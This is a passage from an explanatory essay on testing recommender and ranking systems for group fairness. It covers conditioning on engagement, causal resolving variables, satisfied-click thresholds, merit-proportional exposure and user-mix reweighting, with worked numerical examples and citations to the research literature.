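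If group B's valued items draw low engagement, the ranker places them lower, fewer people discover their creators, and engagement may fall further. A conditioned fairness test can pass at every stage of this cycle because it compares these items with others that have similarly low engagement.

### The causal objection

Behind these examples is a general problem with holding engagement fixed. The ranker cannot respond to engagement that has not happened yet, but it learns from engagement with similar items in the past. Group membership can therefore affect position through a chain:

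group → engagement with earlier items → predicted engagement → position

New items tend to draw the same kind of engagement as earlier ones like them, so comparing items at equal z removes much of the difference that arises along this chain. If prejudice caused the difference, the test hides the effect of prejudice. Past ranking is also part of this chain, because it affects which items people had a chance to engage with.

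The same problem arises in discrimination law. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees but had little to do with job performance. Comparing Black and white employees with the same education would have made the disparity look smaller, because it would have held fixed the requirement in dispute. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias.

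Another difficulty is that z exists only for clicked items. Suppose users would enjoy 100 items from each group, 50 with high engagement and 50 with low. They click all of A's items. They also click the 50 items from B that interest them most, but prejudice makes them skip 25 of the other 50. Two thirds of B's clicks then have high engagement, compared with half of A's, so B appears to do better after the click even though it lost 25 clicks to prejudice.

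The fairness test cannot count those 25 items as wrongly placed because, by its definition, the item the user clicked instead should have ranked higher. Any prejudice in users' clicks therefore becomes part of the test's standard of accuracy, and conditioning on engagement does not remove it. The click-only test has the same weakness.

This could be why the subgroup's items in Google's study lost out on clicks mainly at low engagement, since users may have needed a stronger reason to click them. A more innocent explanation is that the subgroup made items for a small but devoted audience.

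### Choosing which causes to excuse

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define terms for this choice. They draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and call a variable **resolving** if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows **unresolved discrimination** if a chain of arrows leads from the sensitive attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

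Calling department choice a resolving variable in the Berkeley admissions case means accepting the difference in admission rates that it caused and looking only for other effects of gender. Someone who thinks that departments discouraged women from applying would reject that label, even if they agreed with every admission figure.

Conditioning on engagement treats it as a resolving variable, but group membership can affect engagement through several causal chains. A group might make longer videos, which increase watch time, and its members might also face prejudice, which reduces it. A service could accept the first cause and reject the second, but z combines their effects into one number. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that judging every chain separately would be tedious in practice.

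They also distinguish two starting points. A sceptic treats every influence of the sensitive attribute as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. The view they call benevolent allows every influence except those that pass through a designated proxy, such as a person's name. A sceptic would want evidence that engagement is free of prejudice before holding it fixed. On the benevolent view, objectors would have to identify the proxy through which prejudice works.

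More data of the same kind cannot always settle the dispute. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables can, in general, determine whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination, because two different causal graphs can produce identical data. In the worked example, prejudice and clickbait would likewise leave identical click records. Kilbertus's approach therefore requires people to make what *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls "deliberate judgment calls" about which influences are fair.

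*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) applies the idea to rankings. In one example, a simulated moving company ranks applicants by a score based largely on how much weight they can lift. If the company treats this ability as resolving, the method keeps each applicant's actual ability and removes only the other effects of gender and race. If not, the method replaces the ability with an estimate of what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to a chosen reference group.

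A variable can also be resolving for one attribute but not another. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) illustrates this with gender and race at the moving company. A video service might similarly accept lower engagement with videos in a language that few users speak, but not lower engagement due to a creator's ethnicity.

The same method could in principle correct z. If prejudice cuts the time users spend on B's videos from ten minutes to six, the service could count six minutes on a B video as ten and compare it with A's videos that users watch for ten minutes. But the service would have to know the size of the effect. Yang and colleagues guarantee a fair ranking only if the causal model is correct, and a service that estimated the effect from biased or incomplete data could correct too much or too little.

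### When a difference in engagement is legitimate

Engagement can also differ because users prefer one group's items. If group A makes tutorials that solve people's problems and group B makes tutorials that do not, lower engagement with B's items is a good reason to rank them lower. Ignoring engagement would bring back the clickbait problem. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) measure inequality on Twitter using likes and retweets instead of views, partly because engagement includes users' judgement of quality. A measure based on views could improve just because the platform showed people more low-quality posts by underrepresented groups.

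It is often hard to tell which differences in engagement are legitimate. Korevaar, Raghavan and Singh (2022) list "a blurry line between preference and unfairness" among the problems of personalised ranking in their conference tutorial, *Fair and Socially Responsible ML for Recommendations*. They suggest trusting a signal less when the behaviour behind it is more automatic.

Choosing a more deliberate signal may not be enough. The 59.9% figure from Facebook is based on reactions and comments, which take more effort than lingering on a post, yet it still shows a strong preference for the user's own group. Agan and colleagues propose asking a small sample of users what they want to see and training a model to predict where engagement differs from those answers. The service could then use the model to correct engagement on other items. This method doesn't need group labels, but it assumes stated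 preferences are unbiased, and the researchers acknowledge that deliberate choices can also be prejudiced.

### Reporting results with and without conditioning

A service can report several comparisons side by side, as Jung and colleagues do for 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

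| Held fixed | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

The second comparison makes the disparity look small because it controls for details such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but are poor predictors of a weapon. The third controls only for weapons, which are what a frisk is meant to find. It gives a larger disparity than the raw figures because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed.

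Officers discover weapons only on people they frisk, so Jung and colleagues face a problem like the missing z of unclicked items. They estimate the risk for everyone else and check how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. Even a factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon would not have eliminated the disparity. They include race in the risk estimate because leaving out a group attribute can make predictions wrong for that group. A service that estimates satisfaction from engagement could likewise include the group, so that its estimates can reflect a difference such as six minutes on a B video indicating as much satisfaction as ten on an A video.

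For a recommender, the two results are more informative when reported with each group's share of clicks at every engagement level. When accuracy at each level is equal across groups, as in the worked example, the click-only gap comes entirely from differences in these shares, and conditioning on engagement removes all 16 points. Whether removing them is justified depends on why only 40% of B's clicks lead to high engagement.

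The service can investigate this by asking users about a random sample of low-engagement clicks. If the cause is prejudice or product design, users will say they valued two thirds of B's items in this sample and none of A's. If the cause is clickbait, they will say they valued none from either group. Fifty answers per group would distinguish these two extremes, but real cases would usually fall between them and need more. The answers are more credible if users do not know that the survey concerns group bias. Agan and colleagues asked 50 of their Facebook participants what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned race.

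## Other ways to bring satisfaction into a fairness comparison

A service can stop regretted clicks from distorting a fairness test without conditioning on every engagement level. It can leave those clicks out, or treat engagement as the merit that justifies an item's exposure.

### Counting only satisfied clicks

The simplest alternative changes which items count as relevant. The service chooses a threshold τ, such as two minutes of watching, and sets r(j) = 1 if the user clicked item j and z(j) reached τ. Otherwise r(j) = 0. The groups must then have equal accuracy on these satisfied clicks:

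P( g(j) > g(k) | r(j) = 1, r(k) = 0, s(j) = 0 ) = P( g(j) > g(k) | r(j) = 1, r(k) = 0, s(j) = 1 )

In the earlier example of groups A and B, suppose that users click one candidate per query and that only valued items reach the threshold. The tests then report these gaps, in percentage points:

| Ranker | All clicks | Satisfied clicks | Each engagement level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats similar items alike | 12 | 0 | 0 at both |
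| Lifts B's clickbait | 0 | 0 | 0 at high, 24 at low |
| Places B's good items too low | 0 | 16 | 16 at high, 40 at low |

The satisfied-click test passes the fair ranker and fails the one that places B's good items too low. It also passes the ranker that lifts B's clickbait, because it leaves out clicks with low engagement. Some people would accept this because they think makers of clickbait have no claim to a good position. The test at least gives engineers no fairness reason to rank clickbait higher, whereas conditioning on every level of engagement can give them one.

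Low engagement does not always mean clickbait, and ignoring low-engagement clicks can hide a real disadvantage. In Google's study, the ranker placed the subgroup too low mainly when users engaged little. A satisfied-click test with a high threshold would have shown a small advantage for the subgroup. Only examining inter-group pairs separately would have revealed the problem.

Counting only satisfied clicks as relevant also lets us compare pairs that Beutel and colleagues' definition excludes, those in which the user clicked both items. If a user clicks a good documentary and a misleading video, only the documentary counts as relevant, so the ranker has to put it first.

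The result depends on the threshold, however. Suppose a ranker's accuracy for videos that users watch for two to five minutes is 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B. For longer views, it is 0.90 for both groups. With a threshold of five minutes, only the longer views count, so the ranker passes. With a threshold of two minutes and equal numbers of medium and long views, accuracy is 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B, so the ranker fails.

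A low threshold can also bring back the averaging problem. If the ranker's accuracy is 0.80 for medium views and 0.90 for long ones in both groups, but long views make up 80% of A's satisfied clicks and 30% of B's, its overall accuracy is 0.88 for A and 0.83 for B. This five-point gap appears even though the ranker treats similar items alike.

In return, the service measures the gap more precisely. If each group has 1,000 clicks and half of them are satisfied, the standard error of the gap is about 0.029, compared with 0.041 at each of four equal engagement levels. A single comparison also lowers the risk of a false alarm.

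### Exposure in proportion to merit

Pairwise tests measure how accurately the ranker orders items. Another family of criteria specifies how much exposure each group should get. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) begins with a job site that ranks six applicants for a software job. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable, which is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the three men and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three women. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, so an average difference of 0.03 in relevance leaves the women with much less exposure to employers. The paper reports 30% less, but its formula for how attention falls down a list gives 45%.

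Their remedy is to require

exposure of group 0 / merit of group 0 = exposure of group 1 / merit of group 1

where both exposure and merit are averages over the group's items. The women should therefore get about 96% as much exposure as the men. No single order of six people achieves this, so the site shows different orders to different employers, with probabilities chosen to keep the lists as useful as possible. In a nearly identical example, even giving both groups exactly equal exposure reduced a standard measure of usefulness by only 0.4%, and proportional exposure cost less than that.

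*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) applies the same idea to individuals. Over a series of rankings, each person or item should receive attention in proportion to its total relevance. Two drivers with nearly equal scores would take turns at the top.

Singh and Joachims allow relevance to be a rating or any other number, so engagement can serve as merit. Suppose users click items from groups A and B equally often when they see them, watch valued items for eight minutes and leave clickbait immediately. If 80% of A's items and 50% of B's are valued, as before, a click brings an average of 6.4 minutes for A and 4 minutes for B. Each group deserves half of the exposure if merit is measured in clicks, but A deserves 62% and B 38% if it is measured in minutes, because clickbait no longer counts towards merit.

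A group average does not determine which items get the group's exposure. A ranker could give B its 38% of exposure by showing only clickbait from B and still meet the requirement. Singh and Joachims avoid this by looking for the most useful ranking that satisfies the constraint, and Biega and colleagues avoid it by applying the rule to each item. A service that only audits an existing ranker has neither protection.

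Proportional exposure also requires more of the engagement measure than conditioning does. A service can sort clicks into levels knowing only that ten minutes of watching is more than five, but to set exposure in proportion, it also has to decide how much more ten minutes is worth. If it counts minutes, a group with ten-minute views should get twice the exposure of a group with five-minute views. If it counts the square root of minutes, the first group should get 1.4 times as much. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) leaves the choice of function to the designer.

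The same paper also notes that exact proportionality can be impossible. In a list of two, second place gets 63% as much exposure as first place under the usual formula, so an item with nine times the merit of the other can get at most 1.6 times the exposure. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* enforces proportionality in one direction only, so an item with more merit may not get more than its proportional share, but one with less merit may. The ratio of exposure to merit is also undefined for items with no merit, because it requires dividing by zero. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* lists undefined cases and unreachable scores among the flaws of measures that relate exposure to relevance.

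Missing data are probably the greatest obstacle for a recommender, because the service needs the merit of every candidate and has to predict it for items that users did not open. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predicted relevance and assume that it is proportional to true relevance. The criterion can then miss a disparity that faulty predictions cause, as can a test that holds predicted engagement fixed. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) questions whether relevance adequately represents what an item deserves, and notes that systems commonly estimate relevance from clicks. When they do, the criterion rewards clickbait, just as the click-only test does.

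For cases where designers suspect a bias they cannot correct, Biega and colleagues offer the option of giving every item equal attention, whatever its measured relevance. This would protect a group whose engagement suffers from prejudice, but it would protect clickbait equally well.

### When equal merit brings unequal results

A creator may benefit little from a fair share of exposure if it comes from the wrong users. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that allocating exposure in proportion to merit can leave some items with much less impact than they would have had with another item's exposure.

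Suppose a service shows one video to each of 300 users. Half of them are enthusiasts, who would watch video 1 for twelve minutes and video 2 for six. The other half would watch video 1 for four minutes and video 2 for two. Video 1 has twice the merit, so it should reach 200 users and video 2 should reach 100. The most useful way to arrange this is to show video 2 only to the less interested users, because they lose just two minutes each by not getting video 1:

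| | Users reached | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 150 enthusiasts and 50 others | 2,000 |
| Video 2 | 100 others | 200 |

Video 2 has half the merit of video 1 and gets half the exposure, but only a tenth of the watch time. It would have got 1,000 minutes with video 1's audience.

Singh and Joachims offer a second constraint, which requires each group's clicks or purchases, instead of its exposure, to be proportional to its merit. They doubt that it makes sense for single items. In their model, an item's clicks equal its exposure times its relevance, so making clicks proportional to relevance would give every item the same exposure.

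### Comparing groups within each user or across all users

The mix of users also matters for a test that counts satisfied clicks. Prost and colleagues showed this in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022), where one group of items was behind overall but ahead once the mix of users was the same. They compare a per-user gap with an aggregate gap. The per-user gap is the difference in exposure between the two groups' relevant items in one user's list, averaged over users. The aggregate gap pools the relevant items from all lists before comparing the groups.

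Their introductory example has a frequent user, whom the recommender knows well, and a casual user, whom it knows badly. Items from the orange group rank below items from the blue group for both users, but orange has the better average position overall, 4.3 against 4.7. The positions below, in lists of ten candidates, reproduce these averages:

| | Orange items | Blue items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 2, 3 | 1 |
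| Casual user | 8 | 6, 7 |
| Average of all items | 4.3 | 4.7 |

For each user, orange items rank on average 1.5 places lower than blue ones. But the recommender puts relevant items near the top for the frequent user and near the bottom for the casual user. Two of the three orange items are relevant to the frequent user, and two of the three blue items are relevant to the casual user.

Prost and colleagues prove that two properties of users account for the difference between the measures. **Performance** is how much more exposure the ranker gives a user's relevant items than the irrelevant ones. **Competition** is the number of items that are relevant to the user. If n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of relevant items from the two groups for one user, N₁ and N₀ are the totals over all users, and q is the share of items that are irrelevant to that user, then

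aggregate gap = sum over users of [ (1/N₁ + 1/N₀) × n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀) × per-user gap + (n₁/N₁ − n₀/N₀) × q × performance ]

The first part comes from the gaps within lists, and the second comes from each group's mix of users. If exposure in the example is measured by position, the gaps are in places. The first part then lowers the orange group by 1.33 places and the second raises it by 1.67, which leaves it 0.33 places ahead.

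Both users in the example have three relevant items, so competition has no effect. Suppose instead that one user wants a single orange item and another wants five blue ones, and the ranker puts everything each user wants at the top of that user's list. Orange items have an average position of 1 and blue items an average of 3, although no better ranking exists. Pairwise accuracy would be 100% for both groups if the users clicked everything they wanted. In practice, a user who likes both items in a pair may click only one, and the test then counts the other as the wrong choice. Prost and colleagues note that dividing a measure by the best achievable score for each user also largely removes the effect of competition.

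### Giving both groups the same users

Since a live service rarely observes several relevant items in one list, Prost and colleagues estimate the per-user gap by reweighting:

1. The service collects satisfied clicks on randomly boosted items.
2. Engineers choose the user characteristics they want to hold fixed, such as activity, country or time of day.
3. For each item group, they calculate what share of its satisfied clicks comes from each type of user.
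4. They weight each click by the desired share for that type of user divided by the actual share.
5. They compare the weighted averages.

In the example, two of the three orange items are for frequent users. Giving each of those items a weight of 0.75, and the casual user's item a weight of 1.5, reduces the frequent users' share to half. The blue group's weights are the reverse. The average positions become 5.25 for orange and 3.75 for blue, a difference of 1.5 places, which matches the gap within each list.

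When users are divided by many characteristics, some types have too few clicks for counts to be reliable. The engineers can then train a model that predicts how likely a user is to find an item from each group relevant. They must also choose the desired mix of users. Prost and colleagues give every type an equal share, but mention the sensitive group's own mix as an alternative. As with the departments at Berkeley, a different mix can change the size of the gap.

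They tested the method on a simulated recommender in which about 20% of items were relevant to each user. The ranker saw noisy scores and added a small constant to the scores of one group. The reweighted estimate was off by only 0.9 percentage points on average, but the model received the complete description of each user's tastes. A real service has only the data it has recorded, so unrecorded differences between the groups' users would remain.

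This limits what one can conclude from the reversal in the real recommender. Prost and colleagues estimated exposure from each boosted item's original position and the historical chance that users saw an item there. They chose the user characteristics, which included past behaviour and the related query, from experience with the product. Nobody knows the true per-user gap in that system, and another set of characteristics might have given a different answer.

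Still, every item in that comparison had satisfied its user, so controlling for engagement does not control for who the users are. To control for both, a service could reweight the users within each engagement level. That would avoid a separate comparison for every type of user at every level, although uneven weights make each estimate less precise.

### Measuring creators' income

Several recent proposals replace exposure with what creators gain from it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, point out that the same exposure can be worth different amounts. A restaurant gains more from a high position when nearby customers are looking for dinner than in the middle of the afternoon. They define an item's income as

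income = exposure × income per unit of exposure

and require income, added up over many rankings, to be proportional to relevance. Post-click signals enter through the second factor. The researchers derived its changes over time from records of 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 products, using the value of conversions and purchases. When true relevance is unknown, however, they estimate it from clicks per unit of exposure.

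This combination could reward clickbait. Suppose two items draw the same number of clicks, but buyers spend $2 per unit of exposure on one and $0.50 on the other. Under this fairness rule, items with equal clicks should earn equal income, so the item that people seldom buy needs four times as much exposure. The ranker balances fairness against usefulness, but it estimates usefulness from clicks too. The experiments could not reveal this problem because they assigned income records to search results regardless of their content.

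Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, let each provider decide how much it values being seen and how much it values a sale:

gain = sum over items shown of chance of being seen × ( value of being seen + relevance × value of a sale )

A new brand might care most about being seen, while an established one cares about sales. Tu and colleagues therefore call a ranking fair if every provider gets the same proportion of its expected gain. Purchases are a post-click signal, but the simulated users buy every relevant item they examine. The model therefore leaves out clickbait, which attracts users and then disappoints them. Tu and colleagues had no real data on the providers' values, so they drew them at random. They suggest that platforms and providers could negotiate the expected gains, and that merchants who pay more for promotion could expect more. Fairness in this sense means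 keeping to an agreement rather than giving valued items an equal chance.

*The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the creators of the best content earn the most. It treats income as depending largely on views and followers. A follow normally comes after a user has seen something by the creator, so it is a better sign of satisfaction than a view, but the paper does not condition on engagement. In simulations, recommending new items through ordered pairwise comparisons made fair outcomes much more likely and maintained user satisfaction. This approach helped most on new platforms and less where existing bias was strong.

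Other recent work measures exposure without considering satisfaction. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an inequality index from economics that separates differences between groups from differences within them. The index counts exposure given to clickbait the same as any other exposure. Suppose one ranker gives group A's two creators exposures of 4 and 4 and group B's 2 and 2, while another gives each group 4 and 2. Overall inequality is the same under both rankers, but it is entirely between groups under the first and entirely within groups under the second.

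### Following items through the whole system

A fair ranker cannot help items that retrieval has already dropped, so some researchers measure the final outcome of all the stages together. Hsu and colleagues do this for a job site whose ultimate goal is confirmed hires. They define a user's benefit as a weighted sum of outcomes such as clicks and applications, with weights that reflect what the user's group wants. They then use an optimisation method to search for the ranking weights that maximise total benefit minus a penalty for differences between groups. Applications and hires are post-click signals, and they are stronger evidence of value than time spent. But Hsu and colleagues compare groups of users, and say that items made by people need a broader approach.

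A version for items would take the items that users would have valued and count how many reach a visible position. Suppose each group has 100 such items, retrieval passes on 80 from group A and 50 from group B, and the ranker gives a visible position to half of those it receives from each group. A test of the ranker alone would show equal treatment, but users see 40 valued items from A and only 25 from B.

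To estimate these numbers, a service would have to boost items drawn from its whole catalogue, as Prost and colleagues describe. Beutel and colleagues draw only from the candidates that retrieval returned. Most catalogue items will not interest a given user. If one in 1,000 catalogue items satisfies the user, compared with one in 20 retrieved candidates, the service needs fifty times as many boosted items to collect the same number of satisfied clicks.
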